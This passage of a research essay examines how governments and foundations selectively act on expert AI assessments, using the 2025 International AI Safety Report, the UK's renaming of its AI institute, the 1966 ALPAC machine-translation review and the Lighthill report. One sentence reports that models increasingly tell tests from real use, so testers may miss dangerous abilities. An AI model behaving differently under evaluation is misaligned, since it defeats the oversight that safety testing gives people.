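# How funders selectively read expert assessments of AI safety and capability

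## Expert assessments, funders and the ways a report gets used

Governments and philanthropic foundations pay experts to judge what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what harm it may cause, but they seldom act on everything the experts conclude. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed biased outputs among the harms from AI that were "already well established", and recorded wide disagreement among experts about whether people might one day lose control of AI systems. Sixteen days later the British government, which had supplied the report's secretariat, announced that its AI testing institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days after that, the minister in charge cited the same report on the danger from AI models themselves.

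Selective reading means acting on some conclusions of an expert assessment while leaving out others that its authors gave equal or greater weight. An assessment is a report in which experts judge the state, prospects or risks of a technology for someone who must make a decision. The funder is the government body or philanthropy that decides what money, rules or staff to commit. Conclusions are either findings, which describe how things are or are likely to be, or recommendations, which propose what someone should do. Experts often attach conditions to either, and a funder that keeps a recommendation but drops its condition has also read selectively. A selective reading can still lead to a good decision, because selectivity is judged only against the weight the authors gave each conclusion.

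By that standard, the British case is less clear than it first looks. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a UK government press release of 14 February 2025, announced that ministers were renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directing it towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Peter Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. He was also ranking risks by their potential severity, whereas Bengio had sorted them by the strength of the evidence. Bengio noted that some experts think loss of control deserves attention because of its severity, even if its probability is modest.

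Critics objected anyway, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, whose protest appeared in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. According to the article, when Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he promised it would work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. By Bengio's account, the evidence of bias had grown since then.

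### Five kinds of assessment

How much a funder can leave out depends partly on the kind of assessment it has in hand.

In a commissioned single-author review, a funder asks one person for a verdict, as Britain's Science Research Council did in the early 1970s when it asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. More recently, within days of the July 2024 election, British ministers asked the technology investor Matt Clifford how the country could get more out of AI. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) contains his 50 recommendations, and ministers responded to each one. A single author can write quickly and without compromise, but by choosing the author, the funder also chooses much of the review's outlook.

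In a committee report with recommendations, several specialists share the judgement and must agree on a text. The standard historical example is *Language and Machines* (1966), the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee's report on machine translation in the United States. Members who disagree can often settle on a recommendation by adding a condition to it, so committee reports contain more conditions for a hurried reader to miss.

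An evidence synthesis sums up research without making recommendations, so its readers must decide for themselves what to do about the findings. Bengio's 2025 report is an example. It had 96 contributing experts, 30 governments nominated advisers, and the writers had full discretion over the content. A synthesis's scope matters as much as its wording, because funders cannot ignore a finding that was never included. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the next edition, covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The British government commissioned it, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. It excludes bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio attributed the change to extensive consultation and to a United Nations scientific panel that would cover broader ground.

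A model test result records how one AI system performed under set conditions, usually before its release. Most of the systems tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2025 several companies ran such tests and could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. Such a result leaves less room for interpretation than a 200-page synthesis, but Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities.

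An expert survey or forecast collects predictions, often as probabilities or dates. For the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathers and studies predictions. They considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically. Someone who quotes only one end of such a range can mislead readers even if the quotation is accurate.

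### What it means to use a report

Officials who read a report without changing any budget may still have used it. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments handle social research, argued this in her 1979 paper "The Many Meanings of Research Utilization". AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* follows her argument page by page.

Weiss described seven patterns in how research gets used. In the one most people picture, people facing a decision lack some information, and research provides it. She called this expectation "wildly optimistic" and listed the conditions it requires. The decision must be well defined and depend at least partly on information, and the readers must have the authority to make it. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive before the decision is made, and not run against strong political interests. Weiss thought studies did sometimes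 settle decisions directly, but mostly small, low-level ones.

Her other patterns are looser. Basic research may lead to applications simply because it exists, though she thought this rare in the social sciences. Researchers may join journalists, planners and interest groups in trying to make sense of a problem. Partisans may use research to support positions they have already taken, and agencies may benefit merely from having research under way. Ideas from many studies may gradually change how people think. Research and policy may also both follow the fashions of their period.

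Later scholars commonly divide the use of research into three categories. Instrumental use means using research to make a decision, as the AI companies did when they added safeguards in response to their test results. Conceptual use means that research changes how people understand a problem. Weiss had already written in 1977 that officials turn to research more to get their bearings than to find solutions. Carrie Conaway, who has worked between research and education policy, recommends this point to educators who assume that instrumental use is normal. Kyle's letter may be an example of conceptual use. The February press release had described only dangers from people who misuse AI; ten days later, citing Bengio, he added that risks might come from the models themselves.

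Symbolic use means using research to justify a decision already made, or for some other purpose unrelated to its content. Weiss's example is an agency that funds a great deal of research and so gains academic supporters, who defend it when legislators review its budget. The political scientist Christina Boswell distinguishes two kinds of symbolic use: legitimising, where policymakers want research to make them look competent and rational in general, and substantiating, where they want it to back a particular position. Both have some value. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (National Research Council, 2012) points out that when policymakers argue from evidence, even cynically, their opponents find it harder to ignore the evidence or leave it unchallenged.

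The three categories can overlap. Amara, Ouimet and Landry surveyed 833 government officials about university research for a 2004 paper and found that all three kinds of use played a significant role at the same time, with large differences between policy areas. Kyle's letter is hard to classify. It may record a change of mind, but he also uses it to defend a renaming he had announced ten days earlier, and according to The Independent the institute's remit already covered the risk of AI becoming autonomous. Conceptual and symbolic use differ in motive, which is harder to check than money or dates. The National Research Council's committee doubted that officials could sort out their own motives if asked.

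### Four rival explanations

Suppose a funder has acted on some conclusions and not on others of equal weight. Several quite different things could have happened.

The funder may have decided what to do before the experts began. If so, the advice it acts on would probably match positions it already held, and there may be signs that it indicated beforehand which answer it expected or would welcome. The political scientist William Gormley argues that when officials do use science, they more often reinforce an existing opinion than form a new one, and the National Research Council's committee agreed. Kyle (2025), a written statement to Parliament, said that the institute's new name reflected the priorities its team had "always focused on". This fits the explanation, although it is hard to reconcile with Sunak's promise of 2023. The order of publication does not always show who influenced whom.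 Clifford recommended that Britain reform its rules on text and data mining, the copying of works so that computers can analyse them. When his plan came out in January 2025, ministers had been consulting on that reform since 17 December and had already stated a preferred option, but they had probably seen his advice before the public did.

A more mundane possibility is that the funder acts on recommendations that are cheap and fit an existing office. Someone has to be responsible for each recommendation, and a working team with a budget can take one on without a new law or much negotiation. The record of Clifford's plan lends this some support. By January 2026 the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that only half of those on regulation had been met, where ministers depend on separate regulators and sometimes on Parliament. A recommendation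 that fits an existing office can still be expensive, though, as with the AI Security Institute.

Readers may also discount findings they dislike. Unlike an official who has already decided, an official who does this sincerely judges the evidence for an unwelcome finding to be weak, though he would have accepted evidence of the same quality for a welcome one. In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers gave "limited and uncertain evidence" as one reason to put off copyright reform. They could have been discounting the evidence, but they could equally have been judging it soundly or backing down after 11,520 consultation responses, most of them hostile to the government's preferred option. Telling these apart would require a recommendation that ministers liked and that went through on equally thin evidence. Experiments are better suited to this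 than archives because a researcher can hold the evidence constant and vary only whether the reader welcomes the finding.

The last explanation is that the report itself was one-sided and the funder read it correctly. Bengio left the benefits of AI out of scope and told readers that sound policy has to consider them too, while Clifford's brief was growth. A minister who came away worried from Bengio's report and enthusiastic from Clifford's plan would have understood both, without reading either selectively. To check this explanation, a researcher can rank a report's conclusions by weight from the text alone, before looking at what the funder did. The ranking should reflect where each conclusion appears in the summary, how firmly the authors word it and how much space they give it, and a second reader who does not know the outcome should reach roughly the same ranking.

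These explanations are compatible. Kyle's claim about the team's long-standing priorities suggests a settled decision, while his remark that others in the department handle bias suggests that offices divide up the work.

### Coding what happened

To compare cases, each conclusion needs a label for what became of it. Four outcome codes are enough.

| Outcome code | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
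| Acted on | The funder has committed money, rules or staff to the conclusion and kept the experts' conditions |
| Acted on in part | The funder has committed to some of it, or has gone ahead without a condition |
| Acknowledged only | The funder has mentioned it, agreed with it or opened a consultation, and has committed nothing |
| Dropped | The funder has rejected it, abandoned it or never mentioned it |

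Clifford's recommendation 23 is a simple test case. He asked the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and to expand its research on model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. In January 2025 ministers answered "Agree" and promised to confirm the funding in later Spending Reviews, the rounds in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets. Because they had only promised to decide later, the code at that date is "acknowledged only". The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published a year later, states that the 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million to expand work in those same areas, so the code changes to "acted on". Ministers also said in 2025 that they intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, but this does not affect the code because Clifford had not asked for it in this recommendation.

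Two neighbouring recommendations are harder to code. Clifford wanted a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, and ministers partially agreed. By January 2026 they were piloting a marketplace for digitised cultural material with 12 institutions. This is related to his proposal but not the same, so the code is "acted on in part". On text and data mining, ministers announced in March 2026 that the broad exception they had favoured was no longer their preferred option, but they left reform open and proposed to gather more evidence and consider other approaches. The code applies to Clifford's recommendation, not the ministers' version of it, so "acknowledged only" is the better label for now. It would change to "dropped" if ministers let the matter lapse, so every code needs a date.

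Someone other than the funder also needs to do the coding. In the 2025 response, ministers marked six consecutive recommendations on data "Agree" and wrote the same sentence after each, saying that the department would explore how to take the recommendation forward. Money and guidelines later followed for some of this work, but readers could not have told which from the word "Agree" alone. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li makes a similar complaint about the count of 38 out of 50, which he regards as a measure of activity.

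Findings take the same codes, with the extra rule that the funder must commit something new, since a programme that was already running cannot be a response. Under that rule, Bengio's finding on bias gets the code "acknowledged only". Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, but it began in 2023, before the report. He also mentioned his department's work on AI assurance, the independent checking of AI systems, and the government has since created an £11 million fund for that. The fund could support a code of "acted on in part", but ministers presented it as a way to build a market in assurance and did not link it to bias.

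## The 1966 machine translation review, conclusion by conclusion

Clifford numbered his recommendations, so anyone coding them could start at once, but most assessments first need to be split into separate conclusions. *Language and Machines*, the 1966 review of machine translation by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), is a good report for learning how to do this. People usually remember only its conclusion that machine translation had failed, but the committee reached at least eight conclusions that a funder could have accepted or rejected separately.

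### The commission

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had been paying for work on machine translation for about a decade. That October the NSF's director, Leland Haworth, asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three, for a committee to advise them. It first met in April 1964 under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's history of the affair, *ALPAC* (1996), two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with its progress. Pierce told the Academy's president that the evidence had led all the members to the same conclusions, but Hirst notes in *Computational Linguistics* that Hays later claimed to have dissented.

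The committee first set out two grounds that could justify the agencies' spending: research in a challenging field broadly relevant to an agency's mission, and development that clearly promised early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. Much of the money had gone out for practical reasons, so the committee judged machine translation by practical need, and it spent the first 18 of the report's 34 pages on translation in general. It denied only that science had been the agencies' main motive, and it later relied on the scientific ground to recommend support for linguistics, so Hutchins goes too far in writing that it rejected that ground.

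### Splitting the text

A coder who splits a report into separate conclusions reads the whole document, including covering letters, footnotes and appendices, and copies out every sentence that contains a judgment about how things are or a proposal for action. The chapter headed "Recommendations" is not enough. ALPAC's advice that heavy users of Russian papers learn to read them appears near the front and again in an appendix on costs, and its one budget request for research is in a letter printed before the preface. Chapters are also poor units for coding. In a Japanese review of the report, Nagao (1989) summarized its results in fifteen items, the same as the report's number of chapters, and all the committee's formal recommendations were in the last item.

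The coder then splits any sentence that a funder could follow only in part. On page 24 the committee wrote that it was wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science", but that the motive could not sensibly be any foreseeable improvement in practical translation. The sentence combines a recommendation to continue research with a finding that no practical gain was in sight. An agency that stopped all its funding would have accepted the finding and ignored the recommendation. If the coder kept the sentence whole, that agency would seem to have followed the committee's advice.

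The committee added that its attitude might be different if there were a pressing need for machine translation, but that it had found none. Its verdict therefore depended on the demand for translation in the United States, especially within the US government. A reader in another country would have to check the demand there before applying the verdict.

Finally, the coder merges repeated conclusions and ranks the results by weight. In ALPAC's report, the case for computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) carries at least as much weight as the case against practical machine translation. The case for computational linguistics takes up three pages and the case against machine translation six, but the former comes first among the recommendations, and the Academy gave it its own covering letter.

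### The findings and their numbers

ALPAC found no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a government translation agency, had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Forty-five information offices, mostly in government, had told a congressional committee that a lack of translators limited their work. When ALPAC wrote to them, 25 replied and nine clearly confirmed this, but seven of the nine blamed a lack of authorised posts. ALPAC concluded that the agencies had a budget problem, which machine translation research would not solve.

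To compare costs, the committee imagined an agency whose 50 analysts needed 11 million words of Russian translated each year.

| Method | Quality, in the committee's view | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-house translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| JPRS | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output that a person then edits | Fair | $400,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | $80,000 or more |
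| Translators using computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Unedited machine output was by far the cheapest to produce, but the committee also counted the cost of reading it. For every 1,000 words, it cost $13.97 less than a JPRS translation, but tests suggested that people took twice as long to read it, and at $10 an hour the extra time cost 80 cents per reader. The saving disappeared at the eighteenth reader, and one agency routinely made 175 copies of about 90 per cent of its translations.

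Two of the assumptions are weak. The committee also quoted a study by the American Institutes for Research in which readers of unedited output were only about 21 per cent slower, which would put the break-even point somewhere between 65 and 85 readers. It counted every copy as a reader, although elsewhere it worried that agencies were producing translations nobody read. The committee offered its estimates "with diffidence", and the uncertainty matters most for papers with few readers, where the machine may well have been cheaper. For those papers the committee argued instead that the volume was too small to justify a computer centre.

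John Carroll, the committee's psychologist, ran the quality tests. He took six English translations of passages from a Russian book on machines and thought, three by people and three by computers, and had 36 raters judge 144 sentences each. Half the raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and half could read scientific Russian. No one rated two versions of the same sentence or knew which translation a sentence came from. The raters scored each sentence from 1 to 9 for intelligibility. They then read the original, or a careful translation of it, and scored how much it added to what they had understood from the sentence, as an indirect measure of accuracy.

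The undergraduates gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, but every human translation was clearly better on average than every machine translation.

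The committee's argument was weaker when it printed samples from four then-current systems next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration and invited readers to notice that the 1954 sentences were more readable. Hutchins calls this a major flaw in the committee's method, because the 1954 program could handle only a small, restricted set of sentences, and two of the four newer systems were still prototypes working on unprepared text.

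The committee also wrote that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and closely related subjects over ten years. The National Academies' itemised list behind this figure, *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research*, totals $19,806,696, of which the Defense Department supplied $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. The committee warned that other totals were possible, since each sponsor had decided for itself what counted. Pierce's May 1965 draft, *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, had given $15 million.

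Hutchins thinks American machine translation research received closer to $12–13 million. He removes three conferences, ALPAC's own $59,000, a British research group and $1.4 million for work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. These items come to only about $1.6 million. The rest of the reduction depends on his estimate that up to two-thirds of the Air Force's grants paid for developing computer equipment. That estimate is plausible but hard to check, because the Air Force reported only yearly totals.

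### Two areas of spending and a letter

The committee's formal recommendations take up a single page, page 34 (National Academies, *Recommendations*), where it "recommends expenditures in two distinct areas". The first is computational linguistics, including work on grammar, meaning and statistics and "experiments in translation, with machine aids or without". The committee said agencies should fund this work as science, without asking for any foreseeable contribution to practical translation, and should have people competent to judge modern linguistics assess the proposals.

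The other area was improving translation. The committee listed nine subjects for study, including ways to measure quality, speed up human translators, find the causes of delay, compare machine aids and check whether translations were being read.

Page 34 contains no recommendation to cut machine translation research. Readers can easily infer one from the findings, because the committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend substantial sums on mechanising a small, depressed industry. In the preceding chapter, *Avenues to Improvement of Translation* (National Research Council, 1966), the committee said it could not judge how much the government should spend on better translation, but that the money should go to realistic and "relatively short-range goals".

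Hutchins presents the nine subjects as the committee's final recommendations and leaves out computational linguistics. He then explains the Academy's covering letter as a late attempt to fix a report that had failed to support any kind of language processing by computer. Page 34 of the report contradicts him, as does Pierce's draft, which already listed computational linguistics first. Two earlier accounts, Nelson's news report in *Science* (1967) and Josselson's *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960* (1971), got this right. Even people who were close to events can easily miss it. The linguist Mark Liberman had a student job on a machine translation project at Harvard in 1966. In his Language Log post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights of particle physics* (2008), whose title comes from the committee's praise of the new linguistics, he admits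 he had forgotten, if he ever knew, that the report had a positive message.

The Academy feared that the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee's report, "read in isolation", might end research support for computational linguistics as well as reduce support for short-term work on translation. It therefore wanted a separate statement on what computational linguistics needed, which Pierce prepared. Harvey Brooks, whose Committee on Science and Public Policy had reviewed the report for the Academy in March 1966, explained this in a letter to the Academy's president, Frederick Seitz, on 27 July. The letter is printed at the front of the report.

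Pierce's statement repeated much of the report's argument and added a budget. He wrote that work on small models of language had proved "seriously deceptive", so researchers needed large grammars, dictionaries and collections of text. He estimated that one institution could work on a reasonable scale for $600,000 or $700,000 a year and that four or five centres would be justified, for a total of $2.5–3 million a year. He named the NSF as the most suitable source of funding and excluded work aimed at immediate practical uses. Brooks understood that ALPAC endorsed the request, but noted that his own committee had not weighed it against the NSF's other programmes.

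This would have been a large increase for the NSF. The dated grants in ALPAC's list add up to about $1.7 million for machine translation and related work in the year to June 1964, so Pierce was asking for roughly half to three-quarters more. In fiscal 1966, the NSF spent $11.6 million on all its science information activities, the budget heading that probably covered those grants (National Science Foundation, 1966).

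### What became of each conclusion

The figure for the years after 1966 is missing, so it is not known whether the NSF ever spent that money on computational linguistics. The remaining evidence is indirect and doesn't show whether four or five large centres ever existed. The National Science Foundation (1968) reported that its appropriation grew by 3 per cent in fiscal 1968, to $495 million, which left little room for a new programme. Some language research did continue. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research's *Information Sciences--1968* (1969) has a 16-page chapter on its contracts and grants in language and linguistics, and by 1977 the field's journal, the American Journal of Computational Linguistics (1977), was printing a list of NSF linguistics grants. Hays, Henisz-Dostert and Houston (1968), in *Computational Linguistics*, listed 664 publications from 1967 alone, but the list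 also covered documentation, and much of the work had probably been done on earlier grants.

Some officials disputed the findings openly. Two months after publication, a group of government research administrators met in Washington, denied that there was a surplus of translators, and pointed to five facilities around the world that were producing machine translation. Josselson takes this account from the journalist James Titus, who thought ALPAC had relied on data about two years old. Zbigniew Pankowicz accused the committee of hostility and of concealing evidence favourable to machine translation. He worked at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory that had paid $20,000 towards the committee's costs. Friedrich Krollmann, who ran the West German military translation service whose computer-made glossaries ALPAC had admired, complained that only six of the report's 124 pages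 dealt with the state of machine translation.

The committee was harshest about the Air Force's production service, which edited machine output by hand. It wondered why the Air Force paid more for this than JPRS charged for better and quicker work. Yet the Air Force went on supporting Systran, a Russian–English system that grew out of research at Georgetown University. Liberman gathers that the money was for development rather than research. The part of machine translation that ALPAC thought least economical therefore outlasted much of the research it wanted to continue as science. This may be partly because the service already had an office, users and a budget. Users also valued things the committee's cost estimates left out. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists there regularly used unedited machine translations. These cost no less than human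 translations but arrived much sooner.

The table uses the four outcome codes. A budget cut counts as acting on a finding, since it is a decision about money. A missing record gets no code, because it does not show that an agency refused.

| Conclusion | Kind | What followed | Outcome code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful machine translation of general scientific text exists, and none is in prospect | Finding | Agencies made deep cuts in translation research | Acted on |
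| Translation research should continue, as science | Recommendation | Many projects ended, but two universities carried on into the 1970s | Acted on in part |
| Translators outnumber the jobs for them | Finding | Some research administrators disputed it | Acknowledged only |
| The Air Force's edited machine translations cost more than better human ones | Finding | The Air Force went on paying for a Russian–English system | Dropped |
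| Agencies should fund computational linguistics as science | Recommendation | Some language grants continued, with no known total | Acted on in part (provisional) |
| The NSF should spend $2.5–3 million a year on it at four or five centres | Recommendation | Spending figure missing | Not coded |
| Agencies should fund nine kinds of study to improve translation | Recommendation | Carroll's tests influenced later evaluations, but Hutchins names no agency programme | Not coded |
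| Heavy users of Russian papers should learn to read them | Recommendation | Hutchins mentions no follow-up | Not coded |

The best-known finding has the strongest code, and the conclusions with no code all propose something new. That pattern fits selective reading, but the missing spending figure could change it. If the NSF did provide close to $3 million a year, the agencies followed the report quite closely on research, and it was later writers who read it selectively.

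### Whether the report ended the field

Many historians treat the report as the cause of the collapse. According to Hutchins, it ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and made an interest in machine translation "almost shameful". Hirst writes that funders made drastic cuts in Europe and the Soviet Union as well as in the United States. In 1968 the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics dropped "Machine Translation" from its name.

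The report was less decisive than this suggests, because some projects had already ended and others continued for years. The universities of Washington and Michigan ended their projects in 1962. The CIA's support for Georgetown, which had run to more than $400,000 a year, stopped in 1963. Hutchins also dates the end of Harvard's project to 1964, but that is probably a couple of years too early, because the NSF gave Harvard $240,500 in June 1964 and Liberman was still working there in 1966. Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and Texas started again in 1978 with money from Siemens, the German electronics company.

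Nelson reported that the sponsors had become steadily more pessimistic over the previous four or five years and had reduced their funds. ALPAC's list of grants only partly supports this. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in fiscal 1959 to $561,000 in 1962, but then jumped to just over $2 million in 1964. The NSF's awards rose every year from 1961 to 1964. In the year to June 1965, however, Air Force spending fell to $680,000, and the NSF's recorded awards dropped from about $1.7 million to about $540,000. The committee did not deliver its conclusions until August, so its report cannot have caused that fall. The agencies may have held money back while they waited for its advice, and some of the NSF's large grants of June 1964 probably covered the following year.

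The report probably hastened a decline that had already begun and, above all, prolonged it. Its effect on the field's reputation is clearer than its effect on any one budget. A Soviet journal objected at the time that the findings might suit American conditions but were not relevant to the Soviet Union, yet Soviet groups also lost support. Foreign readers seem to have accepted the report's verdict without considering that it depended on the demand for translation.

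### Japan's second look

Japan's planners did check that condition. Nagao (1989), a Kyoto University professor and a leading figure in Japanese machine translation, reported that researchers, makers and users of translation systems met at Oiso in April 1989 and discussed how ALPAC's report stood in light of newer technology. *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989), published by the industry association JEIDA, compared ALPAC's judgements with the state of the Japanese translation market.

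The fullest account in English comes from a visitor, Scott (1990), in *Letters to the Editor*. Bernard Scott worked for Logos, a machine translation company, so he had a reason to like what he heard, but he reported the faults. The Japanese spokesmen said their systems were still far from good enough. One speaker acknowledged that they had the same defects ALPAC had found in the first generation. Fujitsu, the computer maker, had installed its system at more than 300 sites, but only about 10 per cent of them used it. When Scott asked whether progress would come from extending present systems or from new technology, the head of a major laboratory immediately chose new technology.

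Japan kept funding machine translation anyway. Scott estimated the country's translation market at $6 billion a year and growing fast, whereas ALPAC had found the US government spending $13 million. In *Japan*, Kubota (1989), a trade ministry official, described the Japanese language as a barrier to communication with other countries. ALPAC had said it might think differently if demand for translation were that large, so Japanese planners could accept its judgment of quality and keep spending without contradicting it.

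Demand was part of the explanation, but the evidence had also changed. Japanese users reported that the systems cut translation costs by 30–40 per cent, at least where they controlled the style of the input text. ALPAC had seen no such saving at the Air Force. The planners also disagreed with ALPAC about research strategy. They expected breakthroughs in language understanding to come from building translation systems and correcting them in use, whereas ALPAC had wanted to support linguistics as a science and let applications follow. Japan had committed $50 million over six years to a joint translation project with China, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand.

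Scott noticed that no US government advisers came to Oiso. But American officials soon took an interest. In December 1989 the National Academy of Sciences, which had published ALPAC's report, hosted a meeting recorded in the National Research Council's *Report of a Symposium on Japanese to English Machine Translation* (1990). Hutchins dates Washington's change of mind to the early 1990s, when the government resumed support for research and an American panel, JTEC, reported that Japan regarded machine translation as a strategic technology.

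## The Lighthill report and what its funder wanted beforehand

Once a coder has split a report into conclusions, the next step is to find out what the funder wanted and when it made up its mind. The sponsors of the 1966 machine translation review left a fair public record of what they did afterwards, but much less evidence of what they had hoped to hear. The Lighthill report, a British review of AI written six years later, is more useful because letters between Lighthill and the funder survive.

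The Science Research Council (SRC) was the main source of money for scientific research in British universities. In the 1960s it had helped to pay for a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was worried that British AI research was not delivering the promised results. Grant applications were also increasing. In 1971 the council's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill for a report. Lighthill was a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics, an authority on fluid flow and an outsider to AI. Many people have since seen his report, published in 1973, as a major cause of the reduced AI funding that followed.

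### The steer to Lighthill

For *What is science for?*, the historian Agar (2020) went through Lighthill's papers at University College London and the British Library's papers of Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh work. Lighthill's papers include a letter from Flowers dated 20 September 1971, six months before the report was finished. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill an early signal of the answer it would welcome, although the report appeared to be independent.

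The council could have influenced Lighthill without telling him what to conclude. It may have been quite willing to learn that its worries were misplaced, but he probably had some idea which verdict would not surprise it.

Readers of the published report could not have known this. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told them only that the chairman had wanted an independent report from someone outside the field with experience of research across several disciplines. Historians usually see such letters decades later, so anyone trying to predict a funder's behaviour has to rely on signs visible at the time.

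The choice of author was one such sign. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had delayed an important paper on aerodynamic sound for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers, and he had run the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aviation laboratory. A field whose central researchers were working on chess and toy blocks was unlikely to impress him, whatever the council had told him. The council's steer probably agreed with his own convictions, so it is hard to say how much difference it made. This hardly matters for forecasting, because anyone who knew Lighthill's career could have guessed the report's direction in the autumn of 1971.

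Lighthill delivered the report on 23 March 1972 and charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. Flowers replied on 20 April, and the council planned a small group, chaired by Flowers, to settle its own view. Lighthill was to be a member, and so would help judge his own report, alongside five other scientists. He had already named four of the five among the people whose writings or comments he had drawn on. None of the five worked at Edinburgh, which had the country's longest-established AI group.

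### What Lighthill concluded

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term purpose. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people in particular tasks, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, in which scientists build computer models of the brain or of mental processes and compare them with experimental data. Category B was a bridge between the two. The B also stood for "building robots", but Lighthill included any program that imitated a human ability in a small artificial world without doing a useful job there, such as a chess program.

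The council had already seen a similar map. In a survey he made for it in the mid-1960s, Michie drew the field as a dumbbell, with computing and automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other, and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks the two pictures are so alike that Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

Lighthill found progress in automation respectable but disappointing compared with what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same years, such as an automatic landing system for aircraft that regulators had certified as failing less than once in ten million landings. Printed characters had proved surprisingly hard for machines to read, and handwriting seemed out of reach. He praised a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and attributed its success to the amount of detailed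 chemical knowledge its designers had put into it. He expected substantial progress wherever researchers worked closely with a particular industry or science.

Lighthill also cited the 1966 American review as proof that enormous sums had gone into machine translation with little useful result, but left out its case for supporting computational linguistics. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who agreed with most of Lighthill's conclusions, objected to this, arguing that machine translation had failed as technology but had not been intellectually negligible.

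Lighthill thought that computer studies of the nervous system had mainly benefited psychology, by helping researchers rule out theories that could not be made to work. He expected real advances here too, provided the modellers mastered the experimental facts.

His verdict on the bridge was far harsher. He found the evidence "wholly discouraging about general-purpose programs" that tried to imitate human problem-solving over a wide field. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has *n* choices at each step and must look *r* steps ahead, it faces *n* to the power *r* possible paths, so ten choices and ten steps give ten billion. Programs coped only when people supplied rules of thumb, called heuristics, for which paths to ignore. Lighthill reasoned that the intelligence in such a program was the programmer's. He noted that after twenty-five years of work, the best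 chess programs played at the level of an English county club member.

Lighthill discussed one impressive exception in a postscript. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had written a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill called the work brilliant but credited it chiefly to category C, because he thought its main value lay in what it taught psychologists about language.

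In the published report, Lighthill never told the council to stop funding robots. He said he was offering no detailed, costed recommendations, and he predicted that if the bridging work kept failing, it would lose prestige and its funding would eventually fall. He described the report as a "highly personal view", meant to prepare lay members of the council for reading specialist reports. He left out a summary because he thought the report would be valuable only to people who read all of it. He also wrote that Britain should make its decisions only after comparing different informed views.

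The published text is dated July 1972, four months after Lighthill delivered his report to Flowers, the council's chairman. Lighthill removed every specific comment on British research from the published version, so anyone who codes it is missing the passages most likely to have affected individual grants.

### The replies

The council printed the report with comments by four scientists, a format it called a paper symposium. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) disagreed with one another in the *Lighthill Report* on almost everything about the bridge.

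Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, the other main British centre for AI, argued that the letter B should stand for basic research. This research aimed to discover the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, whether or not a machine was economical or worked like a brain. He said that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that finding good heuristics was exactly what they were trying to do. He also expected the other two kinds of work to suffer if the council neglected basic research, because it supplied their new concepts and most of their trained people.

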